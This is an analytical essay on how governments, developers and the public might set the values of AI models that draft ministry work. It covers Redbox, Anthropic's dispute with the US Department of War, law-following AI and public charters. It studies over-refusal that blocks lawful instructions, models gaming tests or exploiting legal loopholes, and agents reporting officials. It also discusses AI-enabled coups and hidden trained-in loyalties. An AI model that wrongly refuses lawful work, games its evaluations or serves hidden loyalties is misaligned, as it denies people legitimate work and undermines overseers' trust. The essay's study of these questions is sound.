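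Anthropic calls its equivalent document a constitution, and rewrote it in January 2026. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI mostly gives its model rules of action, while Anthropic emphasizes character and virtue. The constitution compares the role of Claude, the company's model, to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people across political divides. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral words and keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself. Businesses that build on Claude can adjust these defaults, so a ministry could ask Claude, too, for a one-sided speech.

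The constitution also has a short list of hard constraints that no customer can lift, including one against helping any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. Anthropic argues that people who tried to seize power in the past needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of those soldiers and officials refused. If software does the officials' work, that obstacle disappears unless the software can also refuse.

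A pension reform would not come close to violating this constraint, but a decree postponing an election might. Under the constitution, Claude should consider whether power is being gained through a fair process, whether courts, elections or the press can still check it, and whether it is exercised openly. These questions are sensible, but a model drafting one paragraph of a decree will often have too little information to answer them. Depending on how cautious it is, it could obstruct a lawful emergency measure or draft an unlawful one a paragraph at a time.

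The constitution covers Anthropic's generally available models, and some specialised models don't fully fit it. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies that refuse less often when handling classified material. Since 2024 it has also been willing to agree exceptions to its usage terms with selected government bodies, for example to allow the analysis of foreign intelligence, while keeping its bans on uses such as disinformation and censorship. Like OpenAI, Anthropic therefore has somewhat different commitments for states than for the general public.

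### Redbox

Redbox, a British government chat tool, is a well-documented example of a government adding very little to developers' models. The Incubator for AI, a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), built it, and DSIT described it in an April 2025 record for Britain's transparency scheme. Officials could choose between versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini and give them documents classified up to "official sensitive". They used it to summarise papers, shorten speeches and turn rough notes into sentences. It filled a gap because the Cabinet Office had banned ChatGPT. By February 2025 over 2,000 people in the Cabinet Office, DSIT and the prime minister's office used Redbox, and about 150 more joined each week.

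DSIT deliberately provided the "thinnest possible wrapper" around the models because its team had found that detailed prompts helped with some tasks but produced confusing answers in too many unusual cases. The reason was practical, but the choice had a political effect, because the department wrote as little as it could about how the models should behave and left the rest to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

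Officials using Redbox were responsible for deciding what to ask, whether the answer was good enough and what to do with it. Each response had a note below it saying that models make mistakes. Users could rate an answer from one to five stars, and the developers reviewed the ratings every month. DSIT wrote that the purpose of Redbox was to give access to models, "not to evaluate, improve or rank them".

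That sentence fairly summarises the government's side of this view and also shows its weakness. An official choosing between three models needs to know how they differ, and the department had declined to find out for them. DSIT reported that Redbox had passed its team's tests but didn't describe them. The risks it highlighted from a longer register were that people would use the chat as a search engine and that they would start without enough training. It stored conversations for 30 days in a form that even administrators couldn't read. This protected officials' privacy, but it also meant that nobody could have checked whether a month of briefings consistently favoured one side.

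The code was open, so outsiders could inspect the wrapper. But the wrapper was so thin that the answers depended mostly on the companies' training, which they don't publish in full.

The Department for Business and Trade (DBT) developed its own version from the same code. About 200 people were in a trial of it in February 2025. It used a single model, Claude 3 Sonnet, which drew on uploaded documents, government web pages and Wikipedia. DBT listed biased output as a risk, warned staff about it, told them to check everything, supplied citations and let them report bad answers. But its officials couldn't put the same request to another company's model, which was the easiest check that the original Redbox offered.

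The incubator retired its Redbox code in December 2025. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) explains that DBT's version had by then become quite a different product, now called DBT Assist. Users now choose a tool for a particular job instead of starting with a blank chat. One tool gathers information about companies, and another, the Submissions Checker, reviews papers before they go to ministers. A policy adviser praised the checker for the way it "challenges the clarity of argument and evidence bases".

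A checker needs a standard for good evidence. If DBT writes that standard into the tool's instructions, it is no longer leaving the developer's values alone. Otherwise, the model applies whatever standard it learned from Anthropic, and the developer's values influence the review of advice to ministers. Dennen and Chernbumroong think the most valuable tools in government are specialised ones. If other departments agree, ministries may use thin wrappers only temporarily.

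### Why adding nothing isn't neutral

If a ministry doesn't specify how a briefing should frame the pension reform, or whether it should recommend anything, the developer's defaults determine both.

OpenAI says defaults let people predict what a model will do without writing a full set of instructions each time. The company also accepts that intelligence alone can't determine what is "helpful and safe", and calls this the product of "inherently value-laden decision-making". Dozens of its employees have contributed text to the Model Spec. A ministry that adds no instructions of its own is choosing to adopt their decisions, which may be good ones.

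Defaults written for the whole world are also an imperfect fit for any particular ministry. Developers probably judge which subjects are controversial mostly by the politics of their largest markets, so a model may answer carefully about American abortion law but not about a local dispute over which years of military service count towards a pension.

The model a ministry gets may not behave as the developer's rulebook describes. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow its Model Spec. Training can lag behind a new edition, teach something the company didn't intend, or produce a model that gives the right answers in tests for reasons that don't hold elsewhere. A government could reasonably decide that a developer's defaults are better than anything its own staff would write, but it would need to test the model to know whether that is true.

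### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 the US Department of War tried to make Anthropic give up two limits on the use of Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the dispute, drawing on a court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but kept contractual bans on using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". In January the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept, but it refused on the second day.

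On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a significant risk to the department's supply chain, and three days later the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days. Besides ending a contract, a label of this kind affects other companies that use Claude in their work for the department.

The department relied largely on a memorandum by Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries. Michael pointed to the refusal and to Anthropic's ability to change the model's guardrails and weights. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had once questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, and that this raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software. Press reports in the court record connect the episode with Palantir and the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. The constitutional argument for the contract term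 is that Congress and the courts already limit what the armed forces may do, and a supplier has no obvious right to add limits of its own.

Anthropic answered that it has no back door or remote "kill switch", and suggested that the department had misunderstood the episode with the contractor. It also argued that the department had not given the advance notice the law requires and was punishing the company for its public positions on AI safety.

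Two courts have ruled on two separate labels. On 27 August a federal judge in California set aside the label that the department had issued under a narrower procurement statute, calling it "illegal and baseless" and finding "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia voted two to one to uphold the other label, issued under a broader 2018 law. The majority had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower statute, but it saw no link between the second label and Anthropic's opinions. In its view, the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

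The majority's main argument was about the word "manipulate". The 2018 law covers the risk that any person might manipulate a product to deny its function, and the judges held that manipulation requires no bad motive. They assumed Anthropic's intentions were noble but found them irrelevant. They also gave little weight to the lack of a kill switch. They reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

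In dissent, Judge Henderson read the same word alongside the words around it in the statute, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it means deliberate subversion, which does not describe a company that openly enforces the restrictions in its contract. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (20 November 2026), Morse thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Of the two labels, only the second remains in force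 for now.

The majority's account of training is relevant to ministry paperwork, although neither of the disputed limits is. If a developer manipulates a product's function every time it trains a new version, its defaults are a form of continuing control over the customer's work, and a government that uses the model for sensitive files has some reason to worry about those defaults.

### Whether a company gains a veto over the state

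The obvious objection to keeping the developer's limits is that a private company, often a foreign one, gets to tell a state what it may do. A social affairs ministry might want to send two million pensioners letters about a reform, each adapted to what the ministry knows about the recipient. The minister considers this good communication, but the developer might consider it large-scale manipulation and refuse to allow it. The country's voters didn't choose the developer, and the ministry can't challenge a sentence in the Model Spec in court.

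When the developer is foreign, its government may also influence what the model refuses to do. OpenAI (2025) announced a programme for countries, offering partnerships "in coordination with the US government". It listed preventing governments from using AI "to amass control" among the democratic principles it wanted to spread. A minister in another country might well share that principle and still dislike having the ministry's assistant depend on US cooperation.

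Developers and their defenders reply that the limits are public, so a state knows what it is buying, and that it can always buy from someone else.

The developer's limits are only partly public. Anyone can read OpenAI's Model Spec and compare its editions, while most ministries don't offer this for their own system prompts. But OpenAI warns that the public version may leave out some details, and it can insert system messages that its customers don't see. Contracts with governments are often confidential. The exact limits in Anthropic's agreement with the Department of War matter to every American, yet much of what the public knows about them comes from a lawsuit. A company can also change its rules whenever it likes. OpenAI kept its red lines in October 2026, but it didn't need any customer's consent to keep them and wouldn't need it to drop them.

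The United States can buy from other suppliers, since the Pentagon's own platform already carries three rival companies' models. The department also had leverage over Anthropic, and its response to the company's refusal threatened the company's other business. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised government contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

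A small country has fewer options. OpenAI says that only a few countries can develop the most advanced models. The others can choose among mostly American or Chinese companies, or download an open model, which no one else can later withdraw or alter. For drafting briefings, an open model may well be good enough. It comes with its developer's defaults, but a ministry that holds the weights can train them away, and no company can veto the output. A country that wants the best model available for a sensitive task is more exposed to its developer's decisions. An interface like Redbox that offers several companies' models would at least make it easy to stop using any one of them.

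So the developer's veto is weak for ordinary paperwork, and weaker against large states than small ones. But this also weakens the case for the developer's limits, because if a state can easily replace a supplier that refuses, those limits protect citizens only until a rival accepts the work. Henderson's warning goes further, because a government that can punish refusal may leave no supplier willing to refuse. A limit meant to hold against a state would have to rest on law, or on an agreement among developers that governments couldn't get around by changing suppliers.

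Arguing over vetoes is also odd when the developer's everyday influence doesn't involve refusals. The minister would hear within the hour if the model refused a request for two million letters, but probably wouldn't hear about a default that puts public finances before manual workers in every briefing.

### The pension briefing from an unmodified model

The official in the social affairs ministry opens a tool like Redbox, picks a model and asks for two pages on raising the pension age. The tool doesn't search the web, so the official has attached the finance ministry's forecast, but not the university study, which is in another folder.

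The model writes a tidy, balanced draft that opens with longer lives and rising costs, then gives the case against the reform at about the same length, using builders and nurses as examples. It mentions higher contributions as an alternative. It probably ends with considerations for the minister to weigh rather than a recommendation, since nobody has asked for one. The figures come from the forecast. A comparison with other countries comes from the model's training and may be out of date. The draft doesn't mention the study. It also doesn't show whether the government has already decided, because nobody gave the model that information.

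The official tries a second company's model, whose draft puts the workers first and recommends a slower increase. Both drafts are reasonable. The official prefers the first, perhaps because it is better or because it is closer to what they already thought, and sends it to their superiors under their own name.

If the minister's party adviser had access and asked for a leaflet attacking the opposition's plan, the model might well write it. A single leaflet crosses none of the developers' red lines, and a thin wrapper contains no rule about party work, so the adviser's own code of conduct would be the only obstacle.

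When the opposition wins the election and cancels the reform, the official makes the same request and gets much the same two-page briefing. The new minister wonders why so much of it covers a policy the government has just abandoned. Some months later the developer retires that version of the model, and the next briefing starts with the builders.

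## The view that law and constitution should outrank the minister

An official who refuses to break the law for a minister is doing the job properly. Federal employees in the United States swear to support and defend the Constitution, not the president. French officials must follow a superior's orders unless an order is manifestly illegal and would seriously harm a public interest. People who hold this view want a similar limit on a ministry's model, so that it works for whichever minister is in office but declines a clearly unlawful instruction from anyone. The limit wouldn't affect a briefing on raising the pension age, because the reform and the advice are both lawful.

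Almost everyone, including most people who want ministers to control the model, accepts that human officials should put the law and constitution above a minister's instructions. People disagree about whether software should apply the same limit, since someone has to judge what is unlawful before a court has ruled.

### The argument of *Law-Following AI*

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed case for such a limit. It discusses AI agents, which can write text but also take actions on a computer, such as stopping a payment or changing a database. A chatbot that only drafts documents has fewer ways to break the law, but some governments, such as the United Arab Emirates', plan to use agents widely.

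The argument starts with what a loyal AI agent does when its principal, the person it works for, wants something illegal. That depends on how its developer built it. O'Keefe and colleagues call one kind of loyal agent an "AI henchman". It obeys the law only when breaking it might get its principal into trouble, like a drug smuggler who obeys the speed limit. A law-following agent is just as loyal in lawful matters but refuses illegal ones, even when nobody would find out.

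For human agents, the law already outranks the boss. An employee has no duty to obey an unlawful order and usually can't escape liability by blaming the boss. But fear of prison or a lawsuit keeps many people honest, and it does not deter software.

*Law-Following AI* gives the example of a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. Under US civil rights law, the prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner could not sue it, because it is not a "person" under that law. The state might be immune, and the staff who withheld the medicine would have believed the note, so the prisoner might have nobody to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that governments should prevent such acts by using only AI agents designed to obey the law.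 The law would place duties on the agents themselves without giving them the rights of a person.

The article gives priority to having the agent follow the central parts of constitutional and criminal law and basic tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligence. It doesn't list every law the agent should follow, and it accepts that obeying every law could be too burdensome.

It does not specify how certain the illegality must be. An agent should sometimes be able to do things it thinks may be illegal. Government would be impossible otherwise, since ministries regularly lose court cases over policies their lawyers thought were probably lawful. In unclear cases, the agent could predict what a court would decide instead of relying on its own reading of the law, which might be eccentric. The prediction would have to exclude ways of winning that have nothing to do with the law, such as bribing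 a juror, hiding evidence or getting a pardon.

The agent refuses illegal orders. In hard cases it may consult human lawyers, which would often serve as a warning. The article mentions reporting only as a danger, because an autocracy could use law-following agents to watch dissidents and inform on them. A year later, in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) were more open to reporting and asked whether a government's AI could automatically alert Congress "in appropriate cases". Many American scandals became public because an employee spoke up. O'Keefe and his colleagues expect software to keep secrets by default, which would give officials a reason to use it for their most controversial work.

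If the model only refuses an illegal request, the official can still carry it out by hand. Reporting the request would fix this weakness, but if the model misread a file, its report could put an innocent official under investigation. Officials who feared this would keep their sensitive work out of the system. A more modest option is to record each refusal in a log that the minister's office can't edit and an outside inspector can read.

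### Why abuses of power need cooperation

In October 1973, ten months before his own resignation, Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating the Watergate break-in. Richardson and his deputy both resigned instead. Robert Bork, the third in line, dismissed the prosecutor that night, but the public could see that two senior officials had given up their jobs rather than obey.

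*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues, as Anthropic's constitution does, that a leader who can give the work of soldiers and officials to AI systems needs far fewer people willing to obey. It describes three dangers: a workforce of AI systems loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties trained into a model, and a small group's exclusive access to the most powerful systems. The first is the most relevant to customized models for officials. Among other safeguards, the paper recommends a rule that government AI should not serve partisan interests. No one has yet carried out a coup with AI, so the argument rests on history and incentives.

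Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, describes how power could concentrate without a coup. Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, argues that the main limits on American presidents have been practical. One person can't supervise nearly three million employees, who may delay an order, misunderstand it or never learn what the president wants. A model trained on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts could check every memo against the president's preferences. It could also supply a presidential "opinion" on matters the president has never thought about, such as wetland permits or organic labels. Staff could keep it accurate by occasionally showing the president a few of its decisions.

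In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026) expects the larger shift to come from information flowing up from the departments to a single model that advises the president. A rule about refusing illegal orders would do little about that, because the president, not the model, would make the decisions.

The argument about cooperation only partly supports law-following AI. Rozenshtein values "bureaucratic friction", meaning independent experts, internal dissent and slack. A law-following agent would remove most of this, because it would carry out every lawful order at once, including harsh and foolish ones, and refuse only unlawful ones. People who want elected leaders to have control may welcome that change, since friction slows a minister's ordinary reforms as well as a would-be dictator. But a ministry staffed by perfectly law-abiding software could still give a leader much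 more power than any predecessor had. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* adds that fast, coordinated systems may finish an action before a court can stop it.

Human officials are also a weaker safeguard than the argument sometimes implies. Bork dismissed the prosecutor, and many regimes have found plenty of officials willing to carry out terrible orders. A model that reliably refused such orders could do better than the people it replaced, if anyone can build one.

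### Friedrich and Finer

Political scientists argued over a similar question about human officials during the Second World War. Carl Friedrich, a German-born professor at Harvard, opened *Public policy and the nature of administrative responsibility* (1940) with the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France accepted Germany's seizure of part of Czechoslovakia. Herman Finer, a British political scientist, replied in *Administrative Responsibility in Democratic Government* (1941). He presumed that Friedrich meant the example to show that responsibility to Parliament doesn't work.

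Friedrich thought elected politicians could never specify most of what officials do. Officials make policy as they carry it out, so the public has to depend partly on the officials' own sense of duty. He wanted officials to answer to both the technical knowledge of their profession and the feelings of the public. Other experts could judge whether an official had ignored the technical knowledge.

Finer distrusted a sense of duty that nobody outside could correct, and thought it would lead to officials ruling the public. He wanted elected representatives to direct officials in as much detail as was technically feasible, and to be able to punish them. He accepted that the public might want foolish things, but thought officials had no right to replace what people wanted with what was good for them.

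*Responsibility versus accountability in the Friedrich‐Finer debate* reduces the dispute to a contrast between an accountable official, who does as ordered, and a responsible one, who does what they judge to be best for everyone. The contrast is useful but a little unfair to Finer. He wanted officials to answer to a whole elected assembly, so obeying a minister who deceives that assembly would not satisfy him.

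Language models change both positions. Friedrich's inner check came from years of training and from colleagues whose respect an official wanted to keep. A model has no colleagues in that sense, and its developer writes whatever serves as its conscience. Friedrich's solution, applied to software, therefore resembles the developer's red lines. Finer's ideal is now much easier to achieve. No parliament in 1941 could direct every clerk in detail, but a system prompt can reach all of them. Rozenshtein's imagined presidential model would direct them on matters nobody had raised, but it would do so for one person, which is not what Finer had in mind.

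Law-following AI builds the refusal into the agent, as Friedrich might have liked, but takes its standard from elected legislators, as Finer required. *Law-Following AI* also cites this legislative origin to defend law over values chosen by a company. Legislatures pass laws in public, anyone can read them, and courts can settle disputes about what they mean. No comparable process exists for a developer's ethics.

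### Objections to a model that refuses

Judges decide what is lawful, and a model that refuses an order as unlawful is in effect deciding the question without a hearing. Supporters can answer that officials also have to act before a judge has ruled, and nobody thinks this obliges them to commit crimes. The harder problem is deciding whose interpretation the model should follow when no court is likely to rule. *Law-Following AI* acknowledges that many rules binding the executive never reach a court, which leaves the model with few rulings to predict.

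In the United States, the president's lawyers can issue interpretations that bind the whole executive branch. In 2002 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that harsh interrogation methods, including waterboarding, did not amount to torture. The department withdrew its main opinion two years later. A model that always deferred to such advice would have gone along with the interrogations, but one that never did would put its own reading of the law above that of every lawyer in the administration. *Law-Following AI* leaves open whether Congress could constitutionally require a model that never defers.

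Even a model that knows the law well will make mistakes, and because illegal orders are rare, a low error rate can still mean that most of the instructions it refuses are lawful. If a ministry gives its model 10,000 instructions a day, five of them plainly illegal, and the model catches all five but wrongly refuses 1% of the others, it will refuse about 105 instructions, of which 100 are lawful. Officials would soon look for ways round every refusal. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, suggest that how developers handle over-refusal may decide whether people see the legal limit on a model's obedience as legitimate. A sensible design would probably give officials frequent warnings but rarely refuse an instruction.

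Critics also call a refusing model an unelected veto. Rozenshtein describes the argument behind this objection but rejects it. The US Supreme Court has stressed that the whole nation elects the president, so on this argument a system that copied the president's preferences into millions of decisions might look like the fullest form of democratic accountability.

When the law is clear, there is a good argument for putting it above the minister, because voters elected the legislature too. A minister who dislikes a law can ask parliament to change it, and a model that refuses to break it in the meantime upholds the legislature's decision. The argument gets weaker as the law gets vaguer. Workshop participants asked whether a law-following agent should stick to the text of a statute or look to its purpose. Whoever makes that choice gains influence over every ministry that uses the agent. Human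 officials interpret laws differently, so their errors partly cancel out, while copies of one model would all make the same error. *Law-Following AI* raises a related concern, that a single judge could change how every agent in the country behaves, and suggests using panels of judges chosen at random.

A government can also remove the refusal by fine-tuning an open model, buying from a more willing supplier, or pressuring its present one, as the US Department of War did with Anthropic. DiNapoli points out that most current limits on AI in the US government come from executive orders and agency directives, which don't legally bind the president. *Law-Following AI* therefore proposes legislation. AI agents would have to pass a test of lawfulness before doing sensitive government work, and Congress could void any official act taken by an untested agent. Voiding the act seems the more promising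 idea, because it gives officials a reason to care about the test even if no one punishes them. But a president can veto such a law, as Rozenshtein notes of legislative limits in general, or interpret it narrowly.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, also questions whether developers can technically build lasting legal compliance into a model. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) distinguishes a model that only behaves lawfully from one that treats the law as a duty, and warns that models tend to find shortcuts through tests meant to tell the two apart. A model told to pursue a goal legally may also look for loopholes that legislators did not foresee. For example, if a ministry is told to cut spending, its agent could add lawful but pointless forms until fewer people claim benefits.

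The safeguard still has some value, because removing a refusal takes skilled people, and some of them may object or disclose the change. But the number of people whose cooperation is needed falls from thousands of officials to a handful of engineers.

The last objection is that the law can be unjust, or can be controlled by the people it ought to restrain. In April 1933 a German statute removed Jews and political opponents from the civil service, and a model that followed the law would have drafted the dismissal letters. In China, where the constitution establishes the Communist Party's leadership, a law-following model would largely follow the Party. *Law-Following AI* concedes that its proposal could promote "rule by law" in an autocracy, and its argument depends on the legitimacy of laws in a republic. After the Second World War, the German jurist Gustav Radbruch argued that a statute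 must give way when its injustice becomes intolerable. A model with this exception would have refused to draft the letters, but someone would have to give it a sense of justice, which reopens the dispute over whose values it should carry.

Decent laws can also become oppressive when software applies them without exception. The workshop's participants noted that people resent perfect enforcement even of rules they approve of, such as traffic laws. Legislators often write strict rules because they expect officials to use some discretion.

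### One ministry and three instructions

Parliament has passed a law that cuts disability payments by a fifth for people whom the ministry judges able to do some work. Over the following months, the minister's office gives the ministry's AI agent three instructions.

The first is to recalculate the payments and send letters to 40,000 people, some of whom will no longer be able to afford their rent. The law clearly allows this. The second is to send claimants' medical files to the tax authority, which will look for undeclared jobs. The law lets departments share data when "necessary", and the ministry's own lawyers disagree about whether this qualifies. The third, from the minister's office, is to delete internal messages in which officials warned that the cut would make people homeless. A parliamentary committee has already asked for these messages, and the law forbids anyone to destroy records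 that a committee has requested.

| View of refusal | Benefit cut | Medical files | Deleting the messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always obey the minister | Sends the letters | Sends the files and leaves any challenge to the courts | Deletes them |
| Refuse what is clearly illegal | Sends the letters | Raises the doubt and asks the lawyers | Refuses |
| Refuse on professional conscience | Warns of the harm, and might decline | Declines unless the case for sharing is strong | Refuses, and might tell the committee |

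The benefit cut is uncomfortable for people who hope a law-following model will protect the weak, because the model does not protect these claimants from the cut itself. It does protect them from having the cut carried out carelessly, since it must still apply every exemption in the law and tell people how to appeal, even if the minister's office would prefer a shorter letter. A model that refused to send the letters would overrule a vote in parliament, which is the outcome Finer feared.

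German law has a useful procedure for doubtful orders like the one about medical files. An official who thinks an order is unlawful must tell a superior and, if the superior insists, take the matter one level higher. If that person confirms the order, the official must carry it out and is no longer personally responsible, except where the act violates human dignity or the official can see that it is a punishable offence. An agent could do much the same by stating its doubt and requiring a named person to confirm the order in writing. That would keep the decision with humans and give the courts a record of who confirmed it. But nobody can take the files back once the tax authority has read them, so there is a good case for making the agent wait for the lawyers before any action that can't be undone.

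Only strict obedience to the minister would lead the agent to delete the messages. Finer's own theory would not, because officials answer to parliament through the minister, and parliament can't hold anyone to account for messages it never sees. The agent needs no subtle legal reasoning if it knows about the committee's request, but an office that wanted the messages gone would have an obvious reason not to mention it.

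The instruction to delete the messages may itself be evidence. DiNapoli argues that the prompts and outputs of a president's model could count as records that the White House must keep under US law, and a ministry's records law might also cover its agent's logs. If the agent refuses, someone in the minister's office can still delete the messages by hand in a few minutes. The committee would then learn of the attempt only if the log were stored out of the office's reach.

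## The view that the public should set the values

On this view, the values of a ministry's model should come from an open public process, and anyone should be able to read the result. The model writes in the name of the state, which acts for everyone who lives under it, including people who voted for the losing party. A roofer whose pension depends on one of the model's briefings has as good a claim to shape its instructions as the minister who reads the briefing.

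Supporters point out that few people set these values now. An August 2026 article in Lawfare noted that employees of AI companies write most of the documents that define their models' values, with some outside consultation. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) proposes instead that citizens help draft the principles for training every public or private model used in a country. It argues that rules that the public helps write can earn a legitimacy that engineers can't give them.

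A public charter for training would achieve little if a ministry added a system prompt that nobody outside the ministry could see. Some proposals therefore address system prompts, while others address training.

### Prompt Commons

*Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (Mushkani, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for governing prompts. Mushkani argues that a default prompt in a public office works as a kind of policy. Staff, contractors and vendors share these prompts without formal review, and people then mistake the assumptions of a prompt's author for properties of the model.

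A Prompt Commons is a shared library of prompts that people maintain much as programmers maintain open-source software. Each prompt is plain text with a version number. Its entry lists which group wrote it, which place it concerns, what value it promotes (accessibility, for example), who may use it and every later change. Anyone can propose different wording, and the maintainers record why they accepted or rejected the proposal. If the ministry also keeps logs, an auditor can trace an answer to the exact version of the prompt used to produce it.

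The library can run under three sets of rules. In the open state, anyone with an account may propose prompts, and maintainers remove only spam and unsafe material. In the curated state, a maintainer reviews every prompt, and each release must cover a minimum range of groups and places. Mushkani's checklist for this state also requires at least one counter-prompt wherever the model will help people deliberate. The veto-enabled state adds a right for designated organisations, such as a disability group, to block a prompt they consider harmful. The block delays the prompt and starts a review with a deadline. The reviewers then accept the objection, change the prompt or reject the objection, and must log their decision and give reasons.

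Somebody still has to choose the organisations. A ministry that gave this power to trade unions but not to employers would be taking a side on pensions through that choice alone.

Mushkani would allow the text of some prompts to be withheld because it contains personal details or could help attackers. A ministry could publish each prompt's authorship and history while restricting the text to authorised reviewers. That would satisfy an auditor, but the roofer still couldn't read the instructions.

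### What the pilot found

Mushkani tried the idea in a large North American city. Members of community groups, urban practitioners and a cultural institution wrote 443 prompts about streets and public spaces, and software expanded these to 3,317 by paraphrasing them and varying the scenarios. One model then judged 50 short cases about street design, with only the source of the prompt changing. In each case it could favour cars, propose a compromise, or favour walking, cycling, transit and access.

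Twelve people rated how acceptable the answers were for their own group, without knowing which method had produced them. Two raters came from each of six groups: older people, women, ethnic minorities, disabled people, LGBTQ+ people and religious minorities.

| Source of the prompt | Compromise answers | Mean acceptability, out of 7 | Spread between groups (standard deviation) | Hours to fix a flagged answer, simulated |
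|---|---|---|---|---|
| One author | 24% | 4.35 | 0.86 | – |
| Open library | 48–52% | – | – | 30.5 |
| Curated library | 48–52% | 4.92 | 0.44 | 11.8 |
| Veto-enabled library | 48–52% | 5.48 | 0.66 | 5.6 |
| Six prompts from different groups, combined | 51% | – | – | – |

With the single author's prompt, the model favoured cars in 38% of cases and the alternatives in another 38%. The shared prompts therefore had no lean towards either side to correct, but they did make the model take sides less often, in about 25 cases instead of 38. The comparison also included only one single-author prompt, and another author's might have produced far more compromises or far fewer.

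The ratings are encouraging but come from very few people. The veto-enabled library had the highest average rating, though the six groups disagreed more about it than about the curated library. The groups also resemble those that wrote the prompts. Nobody rated the answers on behalf of drivers or shopkeepers, who might have liked them less.

The last column is the weakest evidence. Mushkani invented a log of 50 flagged answers for each state and calculated how long an assumed procedure would take to deal with them. The figures show how the procedure would work in theory, but they can't predict how quickly a real ministry would respond. Mushkani presents the whole pilot, which used one model and one narrow subject, as an illustration, and accepts that the proposal would be in doubt if shared prompts barely changed answers or made harms slower to fix.

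More compromise isn't always an improvement. A minister choosing between a pension age of 65 and 67, for example, may not need a model that suggests 66. Mushkani thinks more compromise may suit a public consultation but not an emergency, and acknowledges the objection that compromise can favour the status quo and hide who loses.

### The Swiss AI Charter

Prompts only steer a model that someone else has already trained, so some developers have tried to put public values into the training. The Swiss universities behind Apertus, the country's public model, did this with a two-page Swiss AI Charter, which the paper *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) prints in full. The project's researchers wrote the charter's eleven articles themselves, drawing on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, federalism and consensus.

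They consulted the public afterwards by surveying 163 Swiss residents on whether chatbots should follow each article. Of the answers that took a position, 97.3% were in favour, but most of the articles would be hard to oppose, such as the one on giving clear, accurate and useful responses.

Article 7, on collective decisions, is more political. Under it, the model should present information neutrally, but also prefer local solutions and encourage "steady, careful steps instead of abrupt or radical shifts". Many Swiss people may well want this. A government newly elected on a promise of rapid change would see the preference for gradual steps as a bias against its programme. Respondents had to judge the article as a whole, so they couldn't support the neutrality and reject the caution.

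Hernández-Cano's team used a second model to apply the charter in training. For questions on controversial subjects, the team gave the full charter to Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and had it score possible answers from 1 to 9, then compare the best five with one another. The team then trained Apertus to prefer the answers that did well. The recommended system prompt for Apertus also includes a summary of the charter. Nothing suggests that Qwen distorted the Swiss values, but the public had no say over the model that interpreted them.

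The team tested this judge by having Qwen make a good answer worse in stages and checking whether the scores fell. This tests whether the judge can recognise a bad answer, but not whether Apertus obeys the charter. The team also wrote test questions, on topics such as vaccines and the war in Ukraine, for nine kinds of harm that closely follow the charter's article on preventing harm. These questions test part of the charter, but good results on them would be little evidence of how Apertus handles a pension reform.

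Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe the charter as a first version and report plans to open it to wider participation. At the time of the survey, residents could approve of the text but not change it.

### The Public AI Constitution

Thomson is a family of models from the information company Thomson Reuters, built for legal, tax and news work. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, offer it as a blueprint for institutions that want to control their own AI, though it isn't a national model. They started from open Chinese models and wanted principles that the public could inspect, so they rejected the AI companies' constitutions in favour of the Public AI Constitution.

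The document is "public" more because people can read it than because the public wrote it. The Thomson Reuters–Imperial Frontier AI Research Lab's *Publications* page lists fourteen authors and gives the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as the document's basis. The lab invites contributions and debate, but its summary does not mention any public consultation before the release in August 2026.

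Thomson's developers used the constitution more directly than the Swiss team used its charter. They first compared the model's internal activity on politically sensitive questions with its activity on neutral ones, and edited the weights to weaken the pattern that distinguished the two. Then they trained the model on pairs of answers, each containing the model's original answer and a version that experts or other models had revised to fit the constitution.

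They also had five models grade answers on disputed geopolitical topics, and the average score rose by about 75 points out of 100 after these two steps. On a measure of political neutrality, the finished large model scored 97.3%, compared with 51.5% for the model it started from. These gains depend on the graders' standard of neutrality, and gains on disputes between countries may not carry over to disputes between parties over pensions. Chen and colleagues do not claim that Thomson fully follows the constitution.

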